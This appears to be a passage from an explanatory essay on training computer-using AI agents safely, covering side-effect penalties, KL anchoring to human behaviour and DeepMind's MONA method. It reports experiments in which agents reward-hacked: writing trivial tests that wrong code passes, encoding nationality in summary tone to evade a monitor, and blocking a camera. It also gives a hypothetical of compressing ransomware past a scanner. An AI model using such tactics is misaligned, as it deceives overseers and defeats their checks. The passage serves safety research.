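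Restricting the agent's account, as Bechard and colleagues recommend, is more dependable, because the limit holds whatever the agent concludes. Software can also stop an action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In a later test, Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked every incident from its October report, but a test on known cases can't establish how well they would handle new ones.

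### Penalising changes to the environment

A designer who can't list the permitted changes can charge the agent for every change instead. A simple version is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(s, s_b),$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $d(s, s_b)$ measures how far the resulting state $s$ differs from a baseline state $s_b$, and $\beta$ is the weight on that difference.

Suppose the weekly series has 26 meetings left and ten attendees, and each missing meeting and each message counts as one change. Route A removes one meeting and sends ten cancellations, which makes 11 changes. Route D also leaves one meeting missing, but it sends ten cancellations for the series and 250 new invitations, which makes 261. If finishing the task is worth 1 and $\beta$ is 0.01, Route A earns 0.89 and Route D earns −1.61. Routes B and C earn the same as Route A, so the penalty distinguishes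 the harmful route from the harmless ones, which exact matching fails to do.

The result depends heavily on what the measure covers. If it covers the calendar but not people's inboxes, Routes A and D earn the same reward. If it covers inboxes too, the penalty also counts the ten cancellations that the attendees need to receive. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Route A then earns −0.1, and the agent does better by leaving the meeting alone.

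A penalty for side effects also depends on the baseline used to measure change. If the baseline is the state at the start, a meeting that a colleague adds while the agent is working counts as a change, and the agent could raise its reward by deleting it. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing avoids this problem but requires predicting that state. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* objects that neither baseline reflects what people want, so the penalty may apply to every side effect, including welcome ones.

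Shah and colleagues intended their method partly to answer this objection. An agent that infers people's preferences from the initial state of its environment can avoid changes they would dislike and still make changes they would welcome. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. Permanently deleting a file would then reduce the agent's reward more than moving it to another folder.

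A person can sometimes give an agent less opportunity to do damage by making a simple change to its environment. For example, a calendar could hold all outgoing invitations until someone approves them. The agent needs no further training, but the person has to know where damage is likely to occur.

### Searching a route for damage

A judge can look for damage without a formula for the size of each change. The verifier in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* first writes a list of criteria from the user's request, before it sees what the agent did. This list can't anticipate everything that could go wrong. If the user asks for a printer, the criteria may cover the model and the price, but probably not whether the agent added a warranty the user didn't want.

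The verifier then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. A screenshot of the warranty in the shopping basket may not be relevant to any of them, so a judge that checked only the criteria could miss the warranty. The researchers therefore added a separate search of the whole route for unrequested actions with material effects. Such a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but the separate score for how well the agent carried out the steps loses only some points, depending on how serious the side effect is.

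The verifier agrees with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agree with one another. It wrongly accepts 1–8% of failed routes, whereas earlier verifiers accepted more than 30%. These figures measure how well it judges success overall, and side effects are only one reason for failure.

Like SABench's grader, this verifier works without a demonstration, but it can only detect what appears in the record. A screenshot would show the agent choosing "all events" on Route D. If the agent cancelled the series with a command instead, the verifier would have to notice that the identifier was wrong.

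## Optimising results while staying close to human behaviour

If a verifier does not detect a wrong identifier, an agent that has cancelled the whole series still receives full reward. One protection is to reward results but penalise the agent for behaving unlike people, so that it departs from human behaviour only when another approach scores much better.

The developer first trains an anchor policy to imitate human behaviour, then freezes it. The developer then trains a second policy on outcome rewards minus a KL penalty for departing from the anchor. The penalty is meant to keep the agent human-like, whereas Yang and colleagues used one mainly to keep training stable.

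### Deriving the best policy

For a single decision, let $r(a)$ be the expected outcome reward for option $a$, $\tau(a)$ the anchor's probability of choosing it, and $\pi(a)$ the agent's. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which is zero when the two policies are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the anchor.

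*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, add a term $\lambda(\sum_a \pi(a) - 1)$, then set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(a)$ gives $\log\tau(a) + r(a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every option. Therefore

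$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The agent starts from the anchor's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that rises steeply with reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the anchor as the initial belief and the reward as the evidence. When $\beta$ is large, the reward changes the anchor's probabilities only slightly.

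If two options earn the same reward, the trained agent chooses between them in the same proportions as the anchor. In the calendar task, Routes A and D both pass the check, so if the anchor takes Route A 49 times as often as Route D, the trained agent does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Neither a plain outcome reward nor potential-based shaping gives Route A this advantage.

### A familiar route and a better one

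Suppose that 99% of colleagues cancel a meeting by clicking through the calendar and 1% send an interface command. Clicking passes the check 70% of the time, perhaps because a page sometimes fails to load, and the command always passes. Clicking, the familiar route, has $\tau = 0.99$ and $r = 0.7$, and the command, the novel route, has $\tau = 0.01$ and $r = 1.0$.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the ratio between any two options under the best policy. Here it is

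$$\frac{\pi(\text{novel})}{\pi(\text{familiar})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99}\; e^{0.3/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponential is about 20, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 20 to 99.

| β | Probability of the novel route | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 94% |

A matching reward would have driven the command's probability towards zero. The compromise lets the agent adopt the command, but how often it does so depends heavily on the weight $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the command from an occasional choice to the usual one. For every tenfold drop in how often people take a route, the route needs an extra $2.3\beta$ of reward for the agent to remain as likely to choose it.

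The same arithmetic favours a harmful shortcut if the outcome check scores it too highly. Suppose the novel route is Route D, which the check scores at 1.0 although the user would consider it worthless. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the agent takes Route D and spams the team four times in five, and the average value to the user falls to 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the anchor. If people take the command and Route D equally often and the check scores them equally, no value of $\beta$ can allow the command and exclude Route D.

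An anchor is best at blocking strategies that people almost never use, and gives much less protection against common bad habits. If one colleague in 10,000 would take Route D, the agent takes it only 4% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05.

The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. An agent that starts as a copy of the anchor has only an 8% chance of using the command at least once in eight attempts. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a general limit of KL-anchored training, which concentrates probability on what the anchor already does often and can neglect good actions it rarely takes.

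Choosing the penalty's weight is also difficult. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties in language models at the stage of training where they begin to over-optimise the reward. With $\beta$ at 1, the penalty restricted all departures from the reference model equally, including useful ones. Performance deteriorated quickly when the original model was the reference, so the researchers used the best version so far instead. This can stabilise training, but it doesn't tie the agent to human behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but several recent training recipes omit it.

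### Adding new behaviour and dropping old behaviour

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The penalty above, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, penalises the agent for adding behaviour that the anchor rarely shows, and it is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the anchor gives zero probability. But the penalty is small if the agent stops doing most of what people do and concentrates on one human habit.

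The reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, charges the agent for dropping behaviour that the anchor shows. As *TMPO* (2026) explains, its cost becomes infinite as the agent's probability of any action in the anchor's repertoire approaches zero. It doesn't directly charge for anything new. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\tau(a)}{\lambda - r(a)},$$

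where $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies both formulas to the familiar and novel routes, first with 1% of people taking the novel route and then with one person in a million.

| β | Charge for adding, 1% | Charge for dropping, 1% | Charge for adding, one in a million | Charge for dropping, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
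| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 67% | 0.002% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 84% | 0.04% | 83% |

When $\beta$ is smaller than the reward advantage of 0.3, the penalty for dropping human behaviour does little to discourage the novel route, however rare that route is, because the agent only has to keep clicking through the calendar some of the time. For an overseer who wants to rule out strange strategies, the penalty for adding behaviour is much safer.

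Neither penalty always gives better performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics by penalising the model for adding behaviour that the reference lacks, probably because penalising it for dropping the reference's behaviour kept its answers more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) got better results from the penalty for dropping behaviour, because its reference was only a rough guide and the researchers wanted the model to explore beyond it.

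### Stronger play that still resembles human play

The early evidence that an agent can be both strong and human-like comes from board and card games. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained models to imitate human players or used existing ones, then added a search that looks ahead before each move but stays close to the imitator's choices.

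For chess and Go, they used a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but used the imitator's predictions to guide it towards moves that people are likely to play. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises a move's estimated value minus a penalty for neglecting the moves the imitator predicts.

Looking ahead made the programs better at predicting people's moves when the weight on staying close to the imitator was well chosen. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% on chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% on professional Go players. Some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the imitator alone. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, which an imitator without search can't reproduce. The improvement in chess was largest for the strongest players,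 which fits that explanation. When the weight was too low, accuracy fell below the imitator's in both games.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. The table shows results when both players search and always take their highest-rated move. The maximum score is 25. $\beta$ is larger than in the calendar example because the rewards are larger.

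| Policy | Human moves predicted | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator without search | 63.6% | 19.7 |
| Search, β = 10 | About the same | 22.0 |
| Search, β = 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| Search, β = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
| Search without an anchor | 25.3% | 20.0 |

Light anchoring scored higher than no anchoring. Each player searched on the assumption that its partner would play like the imitator, and the anchor made that assumption more accurate. The imitator's own score depends heavily on always taking its most probable move, since it averaged only 8.8 when it sampled moves instead.

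Jacob and colleagues studied Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, in a version without conversation. They put one searching agent against six copies of the imitator. A player equal to the imitator would average 14.3% of the points. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the agent scored 21.1% and predicted human moves as well as the imitator did. With $\beta$ at 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with about 46% for searches with no anchor, and predicted human moves better than those searches did.

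Playing against six copies of an imitator favours an agent anchored to that imitator. Against a mixed group of programs, the anchored agent led the best unanchored one only slightly, 32.9% to 31.3%. None of these experiments included human players.

### Half an hour of human driving

Driving agents can practise in simulation through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles. The copies can learn habits that work among themselves but not with people. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) also trained agents to stay close to a policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving. They rewarded agents only for reaching a destination, and removed vehicles that crashed or left the road.

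They then tested one agent at a time among vehicles that replayed recorded human movements. On unfamiliar scenes, the anchor cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of agents that reached their destination from 67.4% to 76.3%. With the imitator alone, only 44% did. But the anchor also raised off-road events from 7.0% to 9.3%.

The anchored agents also did not copy many of the errors in their data. Replaying the reconstructed human actions in the simulator sent vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time, but the anchored agents went off the road in only about 2–4% of cases on the training scenes. A matching reward would have encouraged the agents to reproduce these errors.

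In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a much larger scale, with about 63 years of simulated driving. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They trained anchors on different amounts of expert human driving and tested the agents in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes with replayed traffic. A collision counts as at-fault if the agent drives into a vehicle in front of it. A drive counts as clean if the agent reaches the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

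| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off-road events | Clean drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds without reducing clean drives. The agents also collided with copies of themselves in 0.2% of cases instead of 1.0%. An imitation method had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% when trained on 52 days of driving and 12.5% when trained on 30 minutes.

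The remaining crashes were less severe. With an anchor, 2.0% of at-fault collisions exceeded 15 miles per hour, the speed above which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 23.3% without one.

An anchor trained on ten minutes of data made the agent worse overall, with total collisions rising from 2.7% to 3.9% and off-road events more than doubling. On unfamiliar recordings, this anchor often gave very low probability to what the driver had done, so the penalty pulled the agent towards confident mistakes. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found a related problem in which overly certain anchors slowed or prevented learning, even when their average action was accurate. A developer with few demonstrations therefore needs an anchor that is not overconfident.

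The anchored agents kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. They also took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for the unanchored agents, whose reward encouraged them to hurry. Some of the safety gain may come from driving more slowly, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of following human conventions.

The imitation method trained on 52 days of data matched human driving most closely on a standard realism test but crashed more than the anchored agents, so resembling people wasn't enough to make an agent safe. On 200 scenes chosen for their many crossing paths, however, the best anchored agents had an at-fault rate of 2.1–2.8%, about the same as the imitation method's 2.7%. The replayed vehicles in these tests can't react to the agent, so the tests are only a rough substitute for real traffic.

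Both driving studies used the penalty for dropping human behaviour. Their results are good evidence that anchoring an agent to human behaviour can teach it human habits, but weaker evidence that anchoring would stop it from adopting a rare and dangerous strategy with a high reward.

### Why coordination favours human-likeness

Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that agents in self-play have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. The copies are as safe if they all drive on the left as if they all drive on the right, so the outcome reward doesn't favour either convention. But once the agent drives among people, only the convention they follow is safe.

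A KL penalty can settle such a choice with almost no loss of reward. When two conventions earn equal reward, both forms of the penalty keep them in the same proportions as in the anchor, however small $\beta$ is. This may partly explain why half an hour of data and a light penalty had such a large effect. When the human approach earns less than another, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the difference, and the agent gives up that reward.

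Most steps in the calendar task don't require coordination with other people. Colleagues don't need to anticipate whether the agent will use the search box or the "next week" button, so choosing the human route doesn't make the task more likely to succeed. Some office work does require coordination. If a team looks for invoices under the supplier's name, an agent that files them by date makes them hard to find. In such cases, an anchor trained on the team's habits could improve results as well as make the agent's behaviour more familiar.

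Self-play needs human data because the agents practise without people. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained unanchored agents among replayed human vehicles instead of through self-play, the collision rate in replayed traffic fell from 27.3% to 19.5%. Rewarding results can itself favour human conventions if those results depend on people during training. Anchoring agents to human data is most useful when practising with enough people would be too slow or dangerous.

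### When the anchor is only a prediction

An anchor trained on demonstrations predicts what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to those predictions may not keep a capable agent close to how people would actually behave.

Suppose the people an agent should resemble would never delete a shared folder, but a model that imitates them gives deletion a probability of 0.5% because it can't rule it out. An agent that copies this model exactly gets no penalty for diverging from it, even though the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes deletes the folder.

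This uncertainty is greatest in new situations. The theoretical argument concerns an ideal predictor that weighs every computer program that could be generating a person's actions. Each program's initial weight is $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length in bits, so simpler explanations start out more likely.

Take any program $\nu$ that predicts the person well. Now build a second program, $\nu'$, that behaves identically until some event $E$ occurs, such as the office's first day with new calendar software, and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. If this change adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the weights satisfy

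$$\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)} \geq 2^{-\Delta}.$$

Until $E$ happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change this ratio. The predictor therefore always assigns some probability to the person turning into a reward-maximiser when $E$ occurs. The agent can wait for $E$ and then start maximising reward. Its total KL divergence from the predictor is at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

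The earlier calculation changes because the penalty for switching applies only once. If the switch adds 20 bits, the KL term is about 13.9 in the units used above. With $\beta$ at 1, a weight that held the novel route to 1% in a single decision, the agent loses 13.9 of reward once. If the new strategy earns an extra 0.3 on each later task, the gains exceed the penalty after 47 tasks. If the switch adds 2,000 bits, this takes about 4,600 tasks, which an agent that works for months might well complete.

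More demonstrations help, but very slowly. They leave fewer simple events unprecedented, so $E$ has to become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Under a limit on total variation distance, another common way to compare policies, only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even when the anchor perfectly imitates the trusted people.

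The argument gives reason to worry about long-running agents that optimise a flawed reward in unfamiliar situations. It is weaker for an agent whose reward and penalty cover one short task at a time, because the agent has little time to earn enough reward to offset the penalty for switching. It also relies on the assumption that neural networks, like the ideal predictor, do not readily rule out simple behaviour.

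### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested that assumption with Mixtral, an open language model now well behind current ones. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student and also served as the anchor. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and that score was the teacher's reward.

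The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty weight. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send empty messages back, and the scorer gave each of these replies a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and so earned more reward. With a budget of 10, it sent empty messages less consistently.

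The teacher used much of its allowed departure from the anchor early in the conversation, when it began sending empty messages. After several of these, the anchor itself predicted more, so continuing to send them added little to the departure. Compared with shorter conversations, longer ones had about the same rate of empty messages under the tighter limit and a higher rate under the looser one, but the average departure per word fragment was lower. Developers who monitor that average could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

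A budget of 10 allows an agent to always do something that the imitator does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has written, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent playing the teacher stayed within its budget relative to the imitator but moved further from real human conversation than the budget allows.

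In GPT-3.5's comparisons of transcripts, the unmodified model beat the budget-10 teacher 85% of the time and the budget-20 teacher 89% of the time. The failure was mild, and the reward measured pleasantness instead of teaching. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish that reward-maximising strategies are simple in general. But it does show a language model redirecting its own anchor into a simple, unhelpful pattern, which is the step the theory most depends on.

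### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask for help. In the calendar task, three plausible models might disagree about the last menu:

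| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This event only" | 100% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| "All events" | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 5% |

If the set of models contains an accurate model of the person, the cautious imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. So the penalty for departing from the imitator's policy is at least as large as the penalty for departing from the person's true policy. An agent with a finite KL budget can't choose "all events" here, because one plausible model rules it out.

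Caution also excludes good alternatives. If one plausible model predicts that nobody would send an interface command, the agent can't send one until further demonstrations rule that model out. In the theory, requests for help become rare over time, but someone has to be available to answer them. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They hope for an agent that avoids catastrophe and performs somewhat better than people, and accept that keeping it close to the imitator may prevent the best possible performance.

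Readers debated that last point in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title. One wrote that the plan seems to work until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if a developer can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate from past "normal behaviour" too. The first reader disagreed, because people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This objection is strong for research, where the value lies in the unfamiliar steps, but weaker for a routine task such as cancelling a meeting.

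Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a classifier fail. They suggested measuring the penalty at several scales, so that both the individual words and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. The summary "the teacher never answers" would look odd even if each empty message seemed likely after the last. No one has tested whether a model would give that summary a low probability.

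*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another LessWrong post, is more hopeful. It suggests that training which changes action probabilities only gradually makes extremely unexpected strategies less likely, though not impossible. A commenter thought the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still write elegant paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking. For a computer-using agent, the equivalent would be a series of ordinary clicks that add up to a harmful result.

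*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the requirement to stay near human behaviour at every step. The agent maximises reward nearly all the time, but its model of the world includes a possible loss far larger than any it has experienced. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the possible loss is 100, a 1% chance of it reduces the expected value of a new route from 1 to about −0.01, so the agent prefers a familiar route worth 0.7. If the agent values even its best option below −1, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who can be a person or another AI system.

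The agent also follows mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from what they do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimising never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The agent is an idealisation that no computer could run exactly, and the guarantee depends on how good the mentors are. In an office, a practical version would probably not issue an interface command until a mentor had done so, but could then issue such commands far more often than any person does.

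## Rewarding steps an overseer approves instead of steps a person took

An overseer can judge an action they have never taken. A colleague who has never sent an interface command may still be able to read one, see that it names a single meeting, and agree that the agent should send it. An approval reward goes to steps that an overseer judges sensible before anyone knows how they turn out, whether or not a person would have taken them. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe an informal version of this idea, a business adviser that would propose actions that look good in advance to a careful supervisor.

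Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer considers the whole task when scoring a step, but training optimizes each step only for its own score.

### Training one step at a time

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in situation $s_i$ is the one with the highest total of present and expected future rewards:

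$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right).$$

The sum gives the agent a reason to do things now that make later rewards easier to get, including things the designer would object to. A myopic agent drops the sum and maximises only $r(s_i,a)$. That would make most agents useless, since the first click of a calendar task earns nothing by itself. MONA therefore adds an approval term:

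$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. During training, a program splits each attempt into single steps and updates the model on each one separately, so success at the fourth step doesn't make the action at the first step more likely.

Suppose an agent has ten meetings to cancel and earns 1 for each meeting that a script marks as done. It expects to cancel seven by normal steps, but it could begin by changing an obscure setting that makes the script mark all ten as done. The overseer doesn't know what the setting does but finds the step odd, so they give it 0.3, compared with 0.8 for opening the first meeting. Ignoring approval for later steps, changing the setting totals 10.3 and opening the meeting totals 7.8, so ordinary training favours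 changing the setting. MONA compares only the 0.3 and the 0.8, so it favours opening the meeting. The overseer only had to prefer the normal step and didn't need to detect the tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues call the tampering strategy multi-step reward hacking, because it needs at least two steps that earn the high reward together but not separately. They use a causal diagram to show why MONA removes the incentive for it. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward in its objective. Ordinary training creates this incentive for every later situation and reward, while MONA limits it to the current step.

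MONA does nothing to stop single-step reward hacking, so the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is. The researchers expect single steps to be easier to check, because one step offers fewer ways to mislead an overseer than ten do and can't lead as far into situations that people don't understand.

Scoring each step does not provide this benefit if the training algorithm adds the scores together, as is usual, because the agent still gains from a step that raises later scores. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with language models by giving two agents the same step rewards and changing only whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

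### Three environments with a loophole

In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, now long out of date, solves small programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, which a model scores for validity and correctness. It then writes code, which earns reward mainly for passing those tests. The scoring instructions don't include how much of the problem the tests cover, so the agent can make the second step easier by writing trivial tests.

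With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that wrong code could pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each kind, the agents with ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, but the MONA agents scored higher on a separate set of good tests.

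In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why a myopic agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and said the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. One limitation of MONA is that it doesn't push the agent towards either a trick or an honest step if the overseer scores them equally. The agent's behaviour then depends on the habits it already had. Agents also sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this single-step hack by penalising long programs.

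In another environment, which concerns hidden reasoning, the agent summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earns 1 and any other earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

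Ordinary training produced agents that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone. In one example, an agent described a Welsh applicant's finances fairly neutrally but expressed more doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, these agents' rewards fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their rewards.

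The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the information in the tone of its summary. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training. An overseer could read such a summary easily and still miss what the agent was using it for.

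The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid game with more steps. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. The researchers varied how many steps ahead they trained the agent to look. An agent trained to look one step ahead pushed in a single box, and agents trained with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find one at which it did so without cheating. MONA also trained the cheating out of an agent that always blocked the camera when training began.

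These environments are small, and the researchers designed them to contain a loophole. The experiments show that changing the training objective can stop an agent from learning a trick, but not how often such tricks would arise in office work.

### Keeping results out of the approval

The overseer's score must not depend on what the action turns out to achieve. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by changing how summaries were approved in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made a loan decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the summary's score. Training still optimized only one step ahead, yet the agent went back to encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because slanted summaries led the fixed model to decisions that earned more reward.

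The researchers list six ways to produce approval scores, starting with the safest.

| Basis for the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Whether the step helps with the overseer's own plan | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be | Excludes benefits the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee high reward without revealing that it comes from a trick |
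| A trial in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Any trick that works in the simulation can earn reward |
| The real result | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the overseer's own prediction to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. It would suit the calendar task too, but clicking "all events" does the damage in a single step, so MONA's short horizon doesn't protect against it. Preventing that damage depends on whether the overseer knows what the click does.

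The size of a step matters for the same reason. A click is easy to judge, but an agent in a terminal can put a whole script into one action. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage by itself. For clicks, also showing the overseer the next screen would probably help. It would reveal a little about the click's consequences, but it would prevent many simple mistakes.

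### What Move 37 would cost

Unlike an agent trained to match people, a MONA agent can outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as the overseer, as measured by the task's reward, when each step's approval equals the overseer's true chance of success after taking over from there. At each step, the agent chooses the action that makes this chance highest, even if the overseer wouldn't have thought of it. For example, if an overseer succeeds 70% of the time by clicking but can see that a command would certainly finish the job, the agent sends the command. The proof assumes that the overseer's estimates are accurate and that the agent learns perfectly.

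The agent won't learn a strategy whose value no overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised even experts.

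They also use Move 37 to explain why losing such moves may be acceptable. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that reliably leads to wins must be good. If an office agent does something baffling and its score rises, it may have found either a better method or a fault in the check. The researchers argue that developers can't assume an overseer will notice the difference. MONA avoids the problem by giving up both the baffling strategies that are better and those that exploit a fault.

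Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage a bad strategy could do. If nine in ten baffling strategies each gain 1 and the tenth loses 20, a developer does better on average by excluding them all. If the tenth loses only 2, excluding them is a mistake. In 2025 the researchers thought the potential harm was still limited, so they recommended more monitoring rather than training the systems of the time with MONA. Agents have become far more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

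The researchers made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware. A scanner would probably catch the malicious code. But if ordinary training penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks compressed code is better.

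### Can the overseer recognise a useful step?

One critic, who examined the same idea before DeepMind tested it, accepts that it removes the incentive it targets but expects it to make advanced AI much less useful. The critic imagines that an agent designing an aeroplane proposes emailing a bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory tempers steel. The email may be an excellent idea, but an overseer would need to know a lot about the design so far to see why.

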